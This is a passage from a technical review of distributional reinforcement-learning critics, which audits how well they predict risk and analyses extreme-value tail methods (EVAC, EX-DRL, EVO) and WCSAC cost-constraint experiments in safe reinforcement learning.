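The table shows the share of predicted gaps that Prasad refuted among the top 2% of each agent's ranking.

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

In the rest of the ranking, the share was between 5% and 20%. Prasad confirmed no real gap in any of the 1,617 states. Some of the clearest failures were Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 rollouts gave the same return, but the critic predicted wide distributions with an excess gap of up to 0.44.

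The fall in refutations further down the ranking means little, because small predictions are hard to refute. To allow for this, Prasad randomly shuffled each agent's predictions among its audited states and repeated the test. At the top of the ranking, the shuffled QR-DQN predictions failed 81% of the time and the real ones 79%. Prasad concludes that the critics place their strongest predictions no better than chance. That conclusion needs some care, because these games contain almost no real gaps large enough to detect, so a large predicted gap would be wrong in almost any state. The audit shows convincingly that the critics predict risk differences that do not exist, but it cannot show from these games whether they would miss real ones.

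A control experiment suggests that the audit can detect real risk and that QR-DQN can learn it, at least when the risk is easy to see. In a ten-step corridor, the agent chooses at each step between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus some amount. The observation includes that amount for every step. The audit confirmed 97% of the audited gaps, and the only misses were states where the gamble had no risk. The correlation between predicted and real gaps was 0.92, compared with about zero in the games. When the amounts were much smaller, the audit still confirmed 96–100% of the real gaps. But the corridor shows the agent its risks and pays out at once. Prasad had no comparable control for risk that arises gradually from the dynamics of a game.

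The false predictions seem to come from the training process. Three QR-DQN agents on Breakout had them in full after 500,000 steps, and they persisted while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents that differed only in random seed did not share them. Since QR-DQN, C51 and IQN represent distributions quite differently, Prasad attributes the false predictions to bootstrapping from a changing policy with a neural network, which all three methods do. Prasad also found that the same kind of network could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly.

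The audit of two pretrained agents for the full Atari games provides less evidence. All 14 of the strongest predictions failed in Breakout, but only 2 of 14 failed in Seaquest. The agents had also trained without the random action repetition used in the audit.

### Acting on the predictions

A wrong distribution might still be useful for choosing between actions. Prasad took the highly ranked states where the two actions' real CVaRs clearly differed and checked which action the critic's CVaR favoured. The table shows the share of correct choices at α = 0.1, next to the share from choosing the action with the higher predicted mean.

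| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, by CVaR | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| QR-DQN, by mean | 44% | 63% | 48% |
| C51, by CVaR | 65% | 28% | 36% |
| C51, by mean | 71% | 56% | 57% |

QR-DQN's risk estimates helped in Breakout and hurt in Seaquest. IQN's also helped in Breakout, choosing correctly 79% of the time against 42% for the mean, but they were near chance in Seaquest and worse than the mean in Asterix. The QR-DQN and C51 percentages each come from only 14 to 35 states, so the smaller differences could be noise. QR-DQN's Seaquest result is more reliable, since the critic chose correctly only 24% of the time at α = 0.25. Prasad found no way to predict in which games the risk estimates would help as they did in Breakout.

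Three plausible repairs also failed, including training agents to maximise CVaR and averaging the quantiles of five critics. The agents trained to maximise CVaR had 88–98% of their strongest predictions refuted. Averaging reduced the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but barely changed it in Seaquest. It produced only eight confirmed gaps, all in Breakout.

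The third repair was recalibration, which fits the best increasing function from predicted gaps to real ones. In the corridor, this removed every refutation and kept nearly all the real gaps. In the games, it could reduce refutations only by shrinking the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their size, and the critic then no longer predicted any real gap. Prasad concludes that the information was missing, so rescaling could not recover it. But these games had so few real gaps that shrinking every prediction towards zero was close to correct.

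The experiment still illustrates how a critic can be calibrated but useless. Suppose, as before, that the layout determines the cost in example A. A critic that predicts a 10% chance of a cost of 100 for every layout is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of all episodes do cost 100. But the agent can't use it to recognise the dangerous layout.

### Frozen policies and flow critics

The games have a few discrete actions, while WCSAC controls robots with continuous actions. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) tested several distributional reward critics, including IQN, inside SAC on four simulated walking and running robots. After training, they froze each policy and compared the critic's distribution with real returns. Their score is the root-mean-square quantile error, after removing any error in the mean, divided by the standard deviation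 of the real returns. A critic that predicted the correct mean with no spread would score 1.

IQN scored 0.73 on Ant, 1.05 on HalfCheetah, 3.99 on Walker2d and 10.36 on Hopper, so on three of the four robots its predicted distribution was no better than a single number. A score near 10 requires a predicted spread roughly ten times the real one. But these simulators are nearly deterministic, so the real spread may have been small, and a modest error would then give a large ratio. Haußmann and Kandemir's new critic did better, but it also scored above 2 on Hopper.

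Groom and colleagues compared IQN and C51 with flow critics, a newer design. A flow critic moves a random number in small steps to a possible return, and a neural network sets the speed of each step. Ordinary flow training pairs starting numbers with target returns at random, so the same starting number can have a high target in one update and a low one in the next, and the predictions drift towards the middle. Their critic, FlowIQN, sorts both sets and pairs them by rank, so a starting number of 0.95 leads to the 0.95-quantile.

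One experiment measured tail error in Machine Replacement, a small problem in which the agent maximises the CVaR of reward at α = 0.1. Another measured the error of the whole distribution in a robot manipulation task. In that task, every critic was trained on the same frozen policy, and 200 rollouts were run from each of 1,578 state-action pairs. The critics had to share a policy because one that correctly predicts low returns for a poor policy would look inaccurate when compared with returns from a better policy.

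| Critic | Tail error, Machine Replacement | Runs that found the best policy | Error, robot task | Success, related robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 1.3 | 6 of 6 | 12.2 | not tested |
| IQN | 5.3 | 6 of 6 | 16.7 | 59% |
| FlowIQN | 7.8–8.3 | 5 of 6 | 18.6 | 56–59% |
| Value Flows | 8.6 | 5 of 6 | 54.2 | 57% |
| FlowIQN without sorting | 48.1–49.4 | 0 of 6 | not tested | not tested |

C51 was the most accurate in both tests, and its tail error was a quarter of IQN's. This fits the fact that C51 can keep small probabilities that a coarse set of quantiles drops. Sorting cut the flow critic's tail error by about five-sixths, but none of the flow critics matched the older designs. Part of the error on the robot task is sampling noise, since the test used 200 rollouts, the same number that gave a misleading result in Prasad's second audit. All the critics were tested on the same rollouts,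 so their ranking should still be meaningful.

FlowIQN can sort only the returns that follow from a single next state, because each stored transition contains only one. Groom and colleagues note that the critic then averages the quantile functions of the different next states, which understates the spread. This would matter a great deal for safety costs. Just before the outcome of example A is decided, for instance, the critic would average 0 and 100 at every quantile level and predict a cost of 10 with no tail.

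### Why good performance is weak evidence

An agent's success is a poor guide to its critic's accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. Value Flows had about three times IQN's error on the robot task, yet agents trained with the two critics succeeded about equally often. In Machine Replacement, IQN's tail error of 5.3 was more than three times the difference in CVaR between the best policy and one that ignores risk, but all six runs still found the best policy.

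In other experiments, too, inaccurate critics earned high returns. In Haußmann and Kandemir's comparison on Hopper, the critic with the worst shape score, 21.26, earned a return of 2,180, close to the best return of 2,187. This also happened with critics that predict only the mean. In *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026), the algorithm with the highest return on Ant also had the largest average gap between predicted and real returns.

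An agent can perform well even if its critic predicts the tail poorly. To choose an action, it only has to rank the options, so an error that affects all of them equally does not change its choice. Many agents with distributional critics act on the predicted mean and never use the tail. Learning a distribution can also improve training when the distribution is wrong. Finally, performance depends on other parts of the system, such as how the algorithm turns the critic's predictions into a policy.

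### From reward critics to cost critics

A cost critic has less room for error, because WCSAC uses its predicted CVaR both to compare actions when updating the policy and to check the policy against a fixed budget when updating the multiplier. An error shared by all actions cancels out in the first comparison but not in the second. Suppose a policy's discounted cost has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the Gaussian formula, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 2.2, within the discounted budget of 2.5. A critic that overstated the spread tenfold, as IQN did on Hopper, would predict a CVaR of about 3.8, and the multiplier would keep rising even though the policy was already safe.

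The suspected cause of the false predictions also applies to WCSAC, which likewise trains a neural network by bootstrapping from a changing policy and, in its later version, uses an IQN. The lack of real risk differences probably does not apply. In robot navigation, one action may lead into a hazard and another around it, so a cost critic has a real difference to learn, as in Prasad's corridor. But the hazard may be a hundred steps away, and the robot may see it only through noisy or partial sensor readings. WCSAC's policy is also partly random, which adds real spread that Prasad's agents mostly lacked. With continuous actions, the policy follows the slope of the predicted CVaR, which a comparison of two separate actions does not test.

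Experiments described earlier suggest that cost critics err in both directions, overestimating in the guarded maze and underestimating early in navigation training. If the size of the error were known, Keswani and colleagues' bound would limit the true CVaR, but the error cannot be determined from the critic alone. With a budget of 25, a root-mean-square quantile error of 5 and α = 0.1, a predicted CVaR within budget guarantees a true CVaR of at most 25 + 5/√0.1, or about 41. A mean-cost constraint with the same error guarantees only that the true CVaR is at most (25 + 5)/0.1, or 300.

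Safety-Gymnasium is a simulator, so Prasad's method could be used to estimate the real cost tail. One would restart from saved states with fresh random seeds, force an action, follow the current policy with its usual randomness, and add up the discounted cost. At α = 0.1, 2,000 rollouts would put 200 outcomes in the tail. The frequency of rare disasters would still be hard to estimate. If one rollout in a hundred ends as in example B, 2,000 rollouts would contain about 20 disasters, and the standard error would be about 22% of the estimated frequency.

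## Rare events and extreme-value models

A training run of a million steps contains only 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. If a disaster has a probability of 0.001 per episode, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that it never happens during the run. At a probability of 0.003, that chance is still 5%. If the disaster has a cost of 1,000 and every other episode has a cost of 0, the CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0, 100 or 300 for disaster probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.003 respectively. All three cases can produce the same data, so adding more quantile levels would not help. A critic can only estimate a tail that is missing from its data if the designer assumes something about the tail's shape.

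Extreme-value models assume a shape for the tail of the cost distribution, so moderately bad episodes can provide information about much worse ones. Agents that use these models have done well in several tests, but in most of those tests the bad events occurred many times during training.

### The peaks-over-threshold theorem

When an episode costs more than a high threshold u, the excess is its cost minus u. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses a theorem from the 1970s about these excesses. For a wide class of cost distributions, the distribution of the excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u approaches the largest possible cost. The class consists of distributions for which the maximum of many independent samples, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution.

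Under a generalized Pareto distribution, the probability that the excess is greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or exp(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail dies away:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. At ξ = 0.5, an excess twice as large is only about four times rarer, once excesses are large.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential.
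- If ξ is negative, the tail stops at an excess of −σ/ξ.

The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which is infinite once ξ reaches 1.

### From the fitted tail to CVaR

Let p be the probability that an episode costs more than u, and let α be smaller than p. The VaR is u + v, where v is the excess that an episode exceeds with overall probability α:

p (1 + ξv/σ)^(−1/ξ) = α, so v = (σ/ξ) ((p/α)^ξ − 1)

To get from VaR to CVaR, we need the average cost beyond the VaR. Davar and colleagues point out that if we raise the threshold of a generalized Pareto tail by v, the new excesses have the same shape ξ and a scale of σ + ξv. Their mean is therefore (σ + ξv)/(1 − ξ). Adding this to the VaR gives

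CVaR(α) = u + (v + σ)/(1 − ξ).

For ξ = 0, v is σ log(p/α). The formula requires ξ to be below 1, since otherwise the CVaR is infinite.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes cost more than 50, and their excesses have a mean m of 26.7 and a standard deviation S of 37.7. One way to fit the curve is to match these two numbers, which gives ξ = (1 − m²/S²)/2 = 0.25 and σ = m(1 − ξ) = 20. For α = 0.001, p/α is 100, so v is 173 and the CVaR is 50 + 193/0.75, or about 307. The fit uses all 100 excesses, while an ordinary sample average would use only the worst episode.

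The answer depends heavily on the shape. The table keeps u, p and σ the same and varies ξ.

| Shape ξ | Largest possible cost | CVaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 130 | 94 | 110 |
| 0 | no limit | 116 | 162 |
| 0.25 | no limit | 160 | 307 |
| 0.5 | no limit | 263 | 810 |

With 100 excesses and a true shape ξ of 0.25, even a maximum-likelihood fit has a standard error of about 0.125 in ξ. With the mean excess unchanged, lowering ξ by that much reduces the CVaR from 307 to 243, and raising it by the same amount increases the CVaR to 406.

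If the threshold is too low, the generalized Pareto curve may not fit the excesses, and if it is too high, few excesses remain. Statisticians often choose it by looking at a plot, but a learning algorithm has to choose again after every update. Davar and colleagues therefore test 20 candidates between the 79th and 98th percentiles and choose the lowest one above which the curve seems to fit. If no candidate passes, they use the ordinary sample average instead.

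### When the assumption fails

The most dangerous failure happens when disasters have a different cause from ordinary bad episodes. Suppose cost is exponential with mean 10 in 99.9% of episodes, and a rare fault makes the other 0.1% cost 1,000. If the fault doesn't occur in training, the data look exponential, and the formula gives a CVaR of 79 at α = 0.001, when the true value is 1,000. A goodness-of-fit test cannot detect the problem, because the data contain no episodes with the fault.

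Bounded costs are a problem for methods that require a heavy tail. The usual benchmark episode cannot cost more than 1,000. The theorem can still apply to bounded costs, but the limiting shape parameter ξ is then zero or negative. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, the correct ξ is −1. With a threshold of 900 and ξ forced up to 0, the mean excess of 50 gives a CVaR of 1,180 at α = 0.001, which is above the maximum possible cost of 1,000.

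The theorem also assumes a reasonably smooth tail. In example A, where a tenth of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, every excess over a threshold of 0 is 100. Their standard deviation is therefore zero, so the fitting formula above divides by zero. Benchmark costs are less extreme, but they are still whole numbers, often with many ties.

Extreme-value models are usually fitted as if the excesses over the threshold were independent samples from one distribution. A thousand stored states from ten bad episodes contain much less information than a thousand separate episodes, because the future costs of states in the same episode overlap. Older episodes also come from earlier policies, whose cost distributions may have different tails.

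### Critics with a Pareto tail

EVAC, short for extreme valued actor-critic, adds a generalized Pareto tail to a quantile critic for reward. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, reverse the sign of the reward so that bad outcomes lie in the upper tail. Extra outputs predict ξ and σ for each state and action. The threshold is the critic's own quantile at level 0.96. Training repeats the following steps:

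1. Draw a return for the next state and action. With probability 0.96 it comes from the critic's quantiles below the threshold, and otherwise from the Pareto tail above it.
2. Discount the return, add the immediate reward (with its sign reversed), and use the total as the target for quantile regression.
3. Draw values from the critic's quantiles above level 0.96, subtract the threshold, and fit ξ and σ to the results by maximum likelihood.

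The third step fits the tail to the critic's predictions, not to observed returns. The fitted curve may smooth noisy upper quantiles, but it adds no independent information about the tail. If the critic predicts zero at every level, as one with 32 levels would in example B, there are no excesses to fit.

The main tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. At each step where the robot exceeded a limit on its speed or tilt, it had a 5% chance of a large penalty. The table shows the percentage of steps over the limit for five trained agents per method. The baselines are DSAC, with one critic, and two versions of an earlier risk-averse method, RAAC. All three use quantile critics without a Pareto tail.

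| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAC | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| DSAC | 27.4% | 50.5% | 20.2% |
| RAAC, two versions | 16.6%, 41.3% | 56.2%, 11.1% | 18.9%, 14.8% |

On HalfCheetah, EVAC earned almost the same reward as DSAC (1,502 against 1,522), but on the other two tasks it earned less than every baseline. Penalties were rare per step but not per episode. A HalfCheetah agent that breaks the limit on 27% of 1,000 steps can expect about 14 penalties. The experiment therefore tests how well agents learn from noisy penalties, and provides little evidence about disasters that may never occur during training.

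Somavaji NS and colleagues also compared predicted returns with real ones from a fixed starting state. On HalfCheetah, the average distance between the two distributions was 15 for EVAC and between 38 and 58 for the baselines. But each critic predicted its own agent's returns, and returns are easier to predict when the agent avoids the penalties. EVAC was also very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Lowering it from level 0.96 to 0.90 raised the share of HalfCheetah steps over the limit from 2.9% to 35.2%, which was worse than two of the three baselines.

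*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to hedging, in which a trader buys and sells options to offset the risk of a portfolio. The critic's targets combine quantiles for the main 95% of the distribution with samples from a generalized Pareto tail. A separate network predicts the tail's scale and shape, restricting the shape to between 0 and 1. As in EVAC, the fit uses the critic's own extreme quantiles.

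The printed loss gives the tail too much weight. It averages the errors for the tail samples and the main samples separately, then adds the two averages, so the worst 5% of outcomes count as much as the other 95%. The critic's median cost would move to the true 0.95-quantile, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 would describe the worst 1% of outcomes, even before bootstrapping repeats the error. If the code follows the printed formula, some of the method's benefit may come from extra caution instead of a better model of the tail.

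The benefit was moderate when Malekzadeh and colleagues ran the trained agents on 5,000 test scenarios. In a volatile market, with both agents trained on CVaR at α = 0.01, the loss exceeded in 1% of scenarios was 13.0 with the Pareto tail and 14.6 without it. The mean loss was slightly higher with the tail, at 5.35 compared with 5.25. At two of the lower volatility levels, the plain quantile critic did slightly better, which Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute to using the same 95% split everywhere. The simulated share price had no sudden jumps, so the test did not include disasters with a separate cause.

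### Fitting the tail to complete episodes

Another approach fits the curve to the total costs of simulated episodes, without a critic. This avoids the circular fit and measures the tail of the total episode cost directly. Davar and colleagues' algorithm estimates CVaR this way, changes each policy parameter slightly, and estimates CVaR again to find the direction of improvement.

The first test of the fitted-tail method used costs that followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly. With 2,000 samples per update and α = 0.002, an ordinary average used only four of them. The fitted tail led to the best policy parameter faster, and its advantage grew as the shape parameter rose from 0.4 to 0.8. In a hedging problem with α = 0.001, where the Pareto model was only approximate, the fitted tail again had lower errors, especially with 1,000 simulated paths instead of 10,000. Neither method settled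 on exactly the right policy. The algorithm isn't practical for neural networks because every parameter needs its own batch of episodes.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed that limitation. Their method fits ξ and σ from the mean and variance of the excesses, as in the numerical case above. Since the resulting CVaR is a smooth function of the simulated losses, a program can differentiate it with respect to all of a network's weights at once, holding the threshold fixed. They prove that the estimate converges to the true CVaR as the number of excesses grows, but only if the tail above the threshold is exactly generalized Pareto. They warn that passing the goodness-of-fit test does not establish that it is.

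The method could also overestimate bounded safety costs. As printed, the program tests a fit with an unrestricted shape parameter ξ, but limits ξ to between 0 and 1/2 when it computes CVaR. In the example with evenly spread costs, a fit with ξ = −1 could pass the test, and the program would use ξ = 0 and return the impossible value of 1,180.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main experiment was a hedging problem with occasional jumps in the share price. They trained one network to minimise the fitted CVaR and an otherwise identical one to minimise the sample average of the worst losses, both at α = 0.001. Over four training runs, the fitted version improved faster at first, but after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data the two had similar validation CVaRs. They then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme thousandth of the market, where the option's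 payoff was highest.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, sample average | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, sample average | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement on extreme paths is large, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that it does not imply an equal reduction in risk over the whole market. The paths with the highest payoff are not necessarily those with the largest hedging loss, and the two networks had similar CVaR, the measure both were trained to reduce.

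The advantage on extreme paths persisted when the number of training paths fell from 400,000 to 50,000, which is still much more data than a robot usually gets. At the simulated jump rate, about 2.5% of paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,000 such paths. The experiment shows that a fitted tail can make better use of rare events in the data, but it does not test whether the method can anticipate events that are absent.

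Neither of these methods has a separate cost budget. Constrained learning could use a fitted tail instead of the measured CVaR of recent episodes to update the safety multiplier, but fitting the tail would require a window much longer than ten episodes.

### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO) enforces a cost budget and is an alternative to distributional cost critics. It keeps an ordinary critic for mean cost and fits the tail to episode costs. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds EVO on CPO, the trust-region method for mean cost. EVO fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the episode costs above their mean and takes a high quantile of the excess. It then requires the mean plus this quantile to stay within budget, which limits VaR rather than CVaR.

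During a single policy update, the fitted excess is a fixed number. If the budget is 25 and the excess quantile is 8, the update limits mean cost to 17. A heavier tail lowers this limit, but the constraint contains no information about which actions produce the tail. The paper's guarantee of zero violations likewise applies to the updated policy's expected cost, not to the cost of every episode.

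The mean is also a low threshold for applying a theorem about extremes. Gao and colleagues report that the curve fits well in their tasks, but acknowledge that it may fit badly when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones. They suggest transforming the costs to widen the gap between the two.

Gao and colleagues prove that EVO's estimate of a high quantile has lower variance than an estimate from quantile regression, and Somavaji NS and colleagues make almost the same argument. For a threshold at the 0.9 quantile and a target at the 0.99 quantile, the formulas imply that the variance is lower by a factor of 11. But EVO's proof uses the same sample size N in both formulas, although only a tenth of the samples exceed the threshold. Counting only those samples in EVO's formula reduces the factor to 1.1.

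The remaining 10% comes from treating the threshold as known. In a sample of 1,000 episodes, the direct estimate of the 0.99-quantile is roughly the tenth-highest cost. We could instead take the 100 episodes above the threshold, find the tenth-highest excess and add the threshold back, but that would select the same episode, so splitting the calculation in two does not reduce the variance. A fitted Pareto curve may well give an estimate with lower variance, because it uses all 100 excesses to estimate two parameters. But the formulas in both papers describe an ordinary sample quantile, so they do not measure that benefit.

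EVO reuses costs from earlier policies to get more excesses. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's. This preserves the mean but not the quantiles. Suppose a risky action always costs 100 and a safe one costs 0. The old policy takes the risky action 50% of the time, and the new policy takes it 10% of the time. The ratio for the risky action is 0.2, so EVO would record a cost of 20 in half of the old samples. The mean is 10, which is correct, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20 instead of 100.

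If the new policy were riskier, the same rule would turn a cost of 100 into 500. The correct approach is to leave the costs unchanged and weight the samples by the ratios when computing the quantiles. For an episode with many decisions, each weight must be the product of the ratios over all steps, and these products vary wildly. Removing the old samples made EVO's fit less stable, as Gao and colleagues expected, but this is not evidence that the fit with those samples is correct.

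Gao and colleagues compared EVO with WCSAC and three other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with six seeds and 10 million steps each. They scored each method by dividing its average return by the share of training episodes that exceeded the budget (plus a small constant), then scaled the scores so that the five methods' scores add up to about 1 on each task.

| Task | EVO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
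| PointGoal1 | 0.275 | 0.172 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.267 | 0.163 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.237 | 0.156 |
| Ant velocity | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 0.233 | 0.146 |
| Humanoid velocity | 0.219 | 0.186 |
| Swimmer velocity | 0.213 | 0.180 |

EVO beat WCSAC on every task and had the best score of all five methods on seven. WCSAC clearly exceeded the budget on CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah. Gao and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC's neglect of extreme samples, but the two methods differ in much more than their tail models. EVO uses a trust region and fresh data for its policy updates, whereas WCSAC uses a multiplier and a replay buffer. The paper describes WCSAC as the Gaussian version, so the result is weak evidence about quantile cost critics. The score also doesn't measure how far costs exceeded the budget.

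An ablation gives more direct evidence for the fitted tail. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant quantile, the agent still met the budget but earned less reward. Fitting the tail took only a few seconds in a training run of about 12 hours.

### Replaying costly transitions

A critic can also miss rare events that are in its replay buffer, because each update uses only a small batch. A type of transition that makes up one-thousandth of the buffer is absent from 88% of batches of 128. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) found that replayed costs in a robot-navigation task could have so little weight in the upper tail that the high quantiles coincided with the mean. A CVaR estimate from such a batch provides almost no information about risk.

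To get more informative quantiles, Enwerem and colleagues replaced each batch of costs with a smooth curve, using kernel density estimation to put a small bell curve around every observed cost. They then added a penalty based on the curve's CVaR to the critic's loss. Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 448 goals, compared with 239 without a penalty and 329 with a penalty on mean cost, but its average safety cost was no lower than without a penalty. As printed, the penalty depends only on the stored costs and not on the network's predictions, so it provides no gradient to show which actions are dangerous. Smoothing also spreads out only the costs already in the batch, so it can't reveal a disaster far beyond the largest observed cost.

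A more direct remedy is to replay high-cost transitions more often. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each critic batch from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest one-step cost. Whether this biases the critic depends on how the program selects these transitions.

Selecting transitions for replay by state and action does not, in principle, bias the cost distribution the critic learns. If the program replays every transition from a dangerous corner five times as often, the critic trains more on that corner, but the mix of outcomes for each action taken there stays the same.

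Selecting transitions by a random outcome changes that distribution. Suppose a single action costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If a quarter of the batch comes from the costliest tenth of transitions and the rest is drawn at random, 32.5% of the batch has a cost of 100. The critic learns a mean of 32.5 instead of 10, and a CVaR at α = 0.5 of 65 instead of 20. With a cost of 1,000 and a probability of 0.01, as in example B, the same sampling raises the costly share from 1% to 3.25%. A critic with 32 levels can then represent the disaster, which it would otherwise miss, but it predicts a CVaR at α = 0.1 of about 310 instead of 100.

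If the state and action fully determine the one-step cost, selecting samples by cost is the same as selecting them by state and action, and the bias disappears. But the benchmark robots have limited sensors, so two situations that give the critic identical inputs can have different costs. EVO's replay rule also selects by outcome, since it favours samples far out in the fitted tails of the reward and cost distributions.

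The standard correction weights each sample by its original probability divided by its probability in the batch. In the example with a cost of 100, the costly transitions get a weight of 0.1/0.325, or about 0.31, and the others get 0.9/0.675, or about 1.33. The critic then learns the original distribution on average, while training on costly transitions more than three times as often.

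## Comparisons with methods that constrain mean cost

Agents with distributional cost critics have often had lower cost tails than SAC-Lagrangian, but it is seldom clear that tail information caused the improvement. A convincing comparison would measure the tail on real episodes, match the methods for reward and training time, and isolate the cause of any gain. Most published comparisons fail to do at least one of these. In several, the tail-aware agent also had a much lower mean cost, so a mean-cost method with a smaller budget might have reduced the tail as much.

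Since costs are never negative, CVaR is at most the mean cost divided by α. Keeping the mean cost at or below αd therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most d. For example, with α = 0.1 and a CVaR budget of 25, any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less meets the budget. Such a strict limit on the mean may give up a lot of reward, but it needs no distributional critic, which makes it a natural baseline.

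### The first WCSAC results

In the original WCSAC paper, Yang and colleagues measured the tail of the cost distribution in StaticEnv, a simple task with one fixed hazard, using a budget of 15. They trained every method for 3 million steps with three seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
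| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within budget, but about 99% of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Its tail cost was more than twice that of plain SAC, which ignores cost.

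WCSAC trained at α = 0.1 brought the CVaR down to 14.3, just within budget, and earned less reward. It also cut the mean cost tenfold, so the CVaR was still about ten times the mean, the largest ratio possible. Cost became rarer or smaller, but no less concentrated. Any policy with a mean cost of 1.5 or less meets the tail limit automatically, and WCSAC's mean was 1.4. SAC-Lagrangian with a mean-cost budget of 1.5 would therefore have met the same tail limit if it had kept to that budget, but the experiment did not include this baseline.

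The result at α = 0.9 is harder to explain. SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR at α = 0.9 was 15.9, so the constraint required a reduction of only about 6%. Yet mean cost fell by 71%, and return rose. The Gaussian formula may account for part of this. The table implies that the standard deviation of SAC-Lagrangian's costs was at least 42, so a Gaussian critic with the correct mean and variance would have estimated that policy's CVaR at 22 or more. Ignoring discounting, that is about 50% over budget, and the multiplier would have penalized cost much more heavily than a nearly risk-neutral constraint should.

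The result is also in doubt because Yang and colleagues pooled all 300 episodes across seeds before picking the worst 30, which could all have come from a single bad training run. The pooled tail therefore mixes the risk of a bad episode with the risk of a bad training run. A designer who can test policies before deployment can discard the policy from a bad run, but can't discard bad episodes once a policy is in use.

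### Separating the critic from the constraint

The longer journal version has a more informative design. Yang and colleagues trained WCSAC with the Gaussian critic and with the quantile critic (an IQN), each at α = 1 and α = 0.5. The Gaussian version at α = 1 is SAC-Lagrangian. The baselines included PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a safety multiplier to proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that learns only from data collected with its current policy. They trained each method with ten seeds, for 1.5 million steps in StaticEnv and 4.5 million in the two harder tasks, then tested it on 1,000 episodes in total. Each cell below gives return, mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.5, in that order.

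| Method | StaticEnv, budget 8 | PointGoal1, budget 25 | CarButton1, budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.87 / 18.5 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| CPO | −0.63 / 9.3 / 14.7 | 21.5 / 43.0 / 50.4 | 3.6 / 80.2 / 116.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.76 / 6.3 / 8.9 | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.5 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 0.75 / 8.0 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
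| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 0.66 / 6.2 / 7.3 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 0.46 / 7.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 0.40 / 5.1 / 7.2 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic at α = 0.5 met the tail limit in all three tasks. Meeting the limit greatly reduced its return in the two harder tasks, to 9.2 on PointGoal1 and 0.6 on CarButton1, compared with 28.9 and 21.4 for unconstrained SAC.

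Most of the improvement over SAC-Lagrangian came from changing the critic rather than from constraining the tail. On PointGoal1, replacing the Gaussian critic with the quantile critic at α = 1 lowered the CVaR from 61.2 to 28.7, although both versions constrain the mean. Constraining the tail by reducing α to 0.5 lowered it further, to 22.6. The change of critic therefore accounts for 84% of the total reduction on PointGoal1 and 80% on CarButton1.

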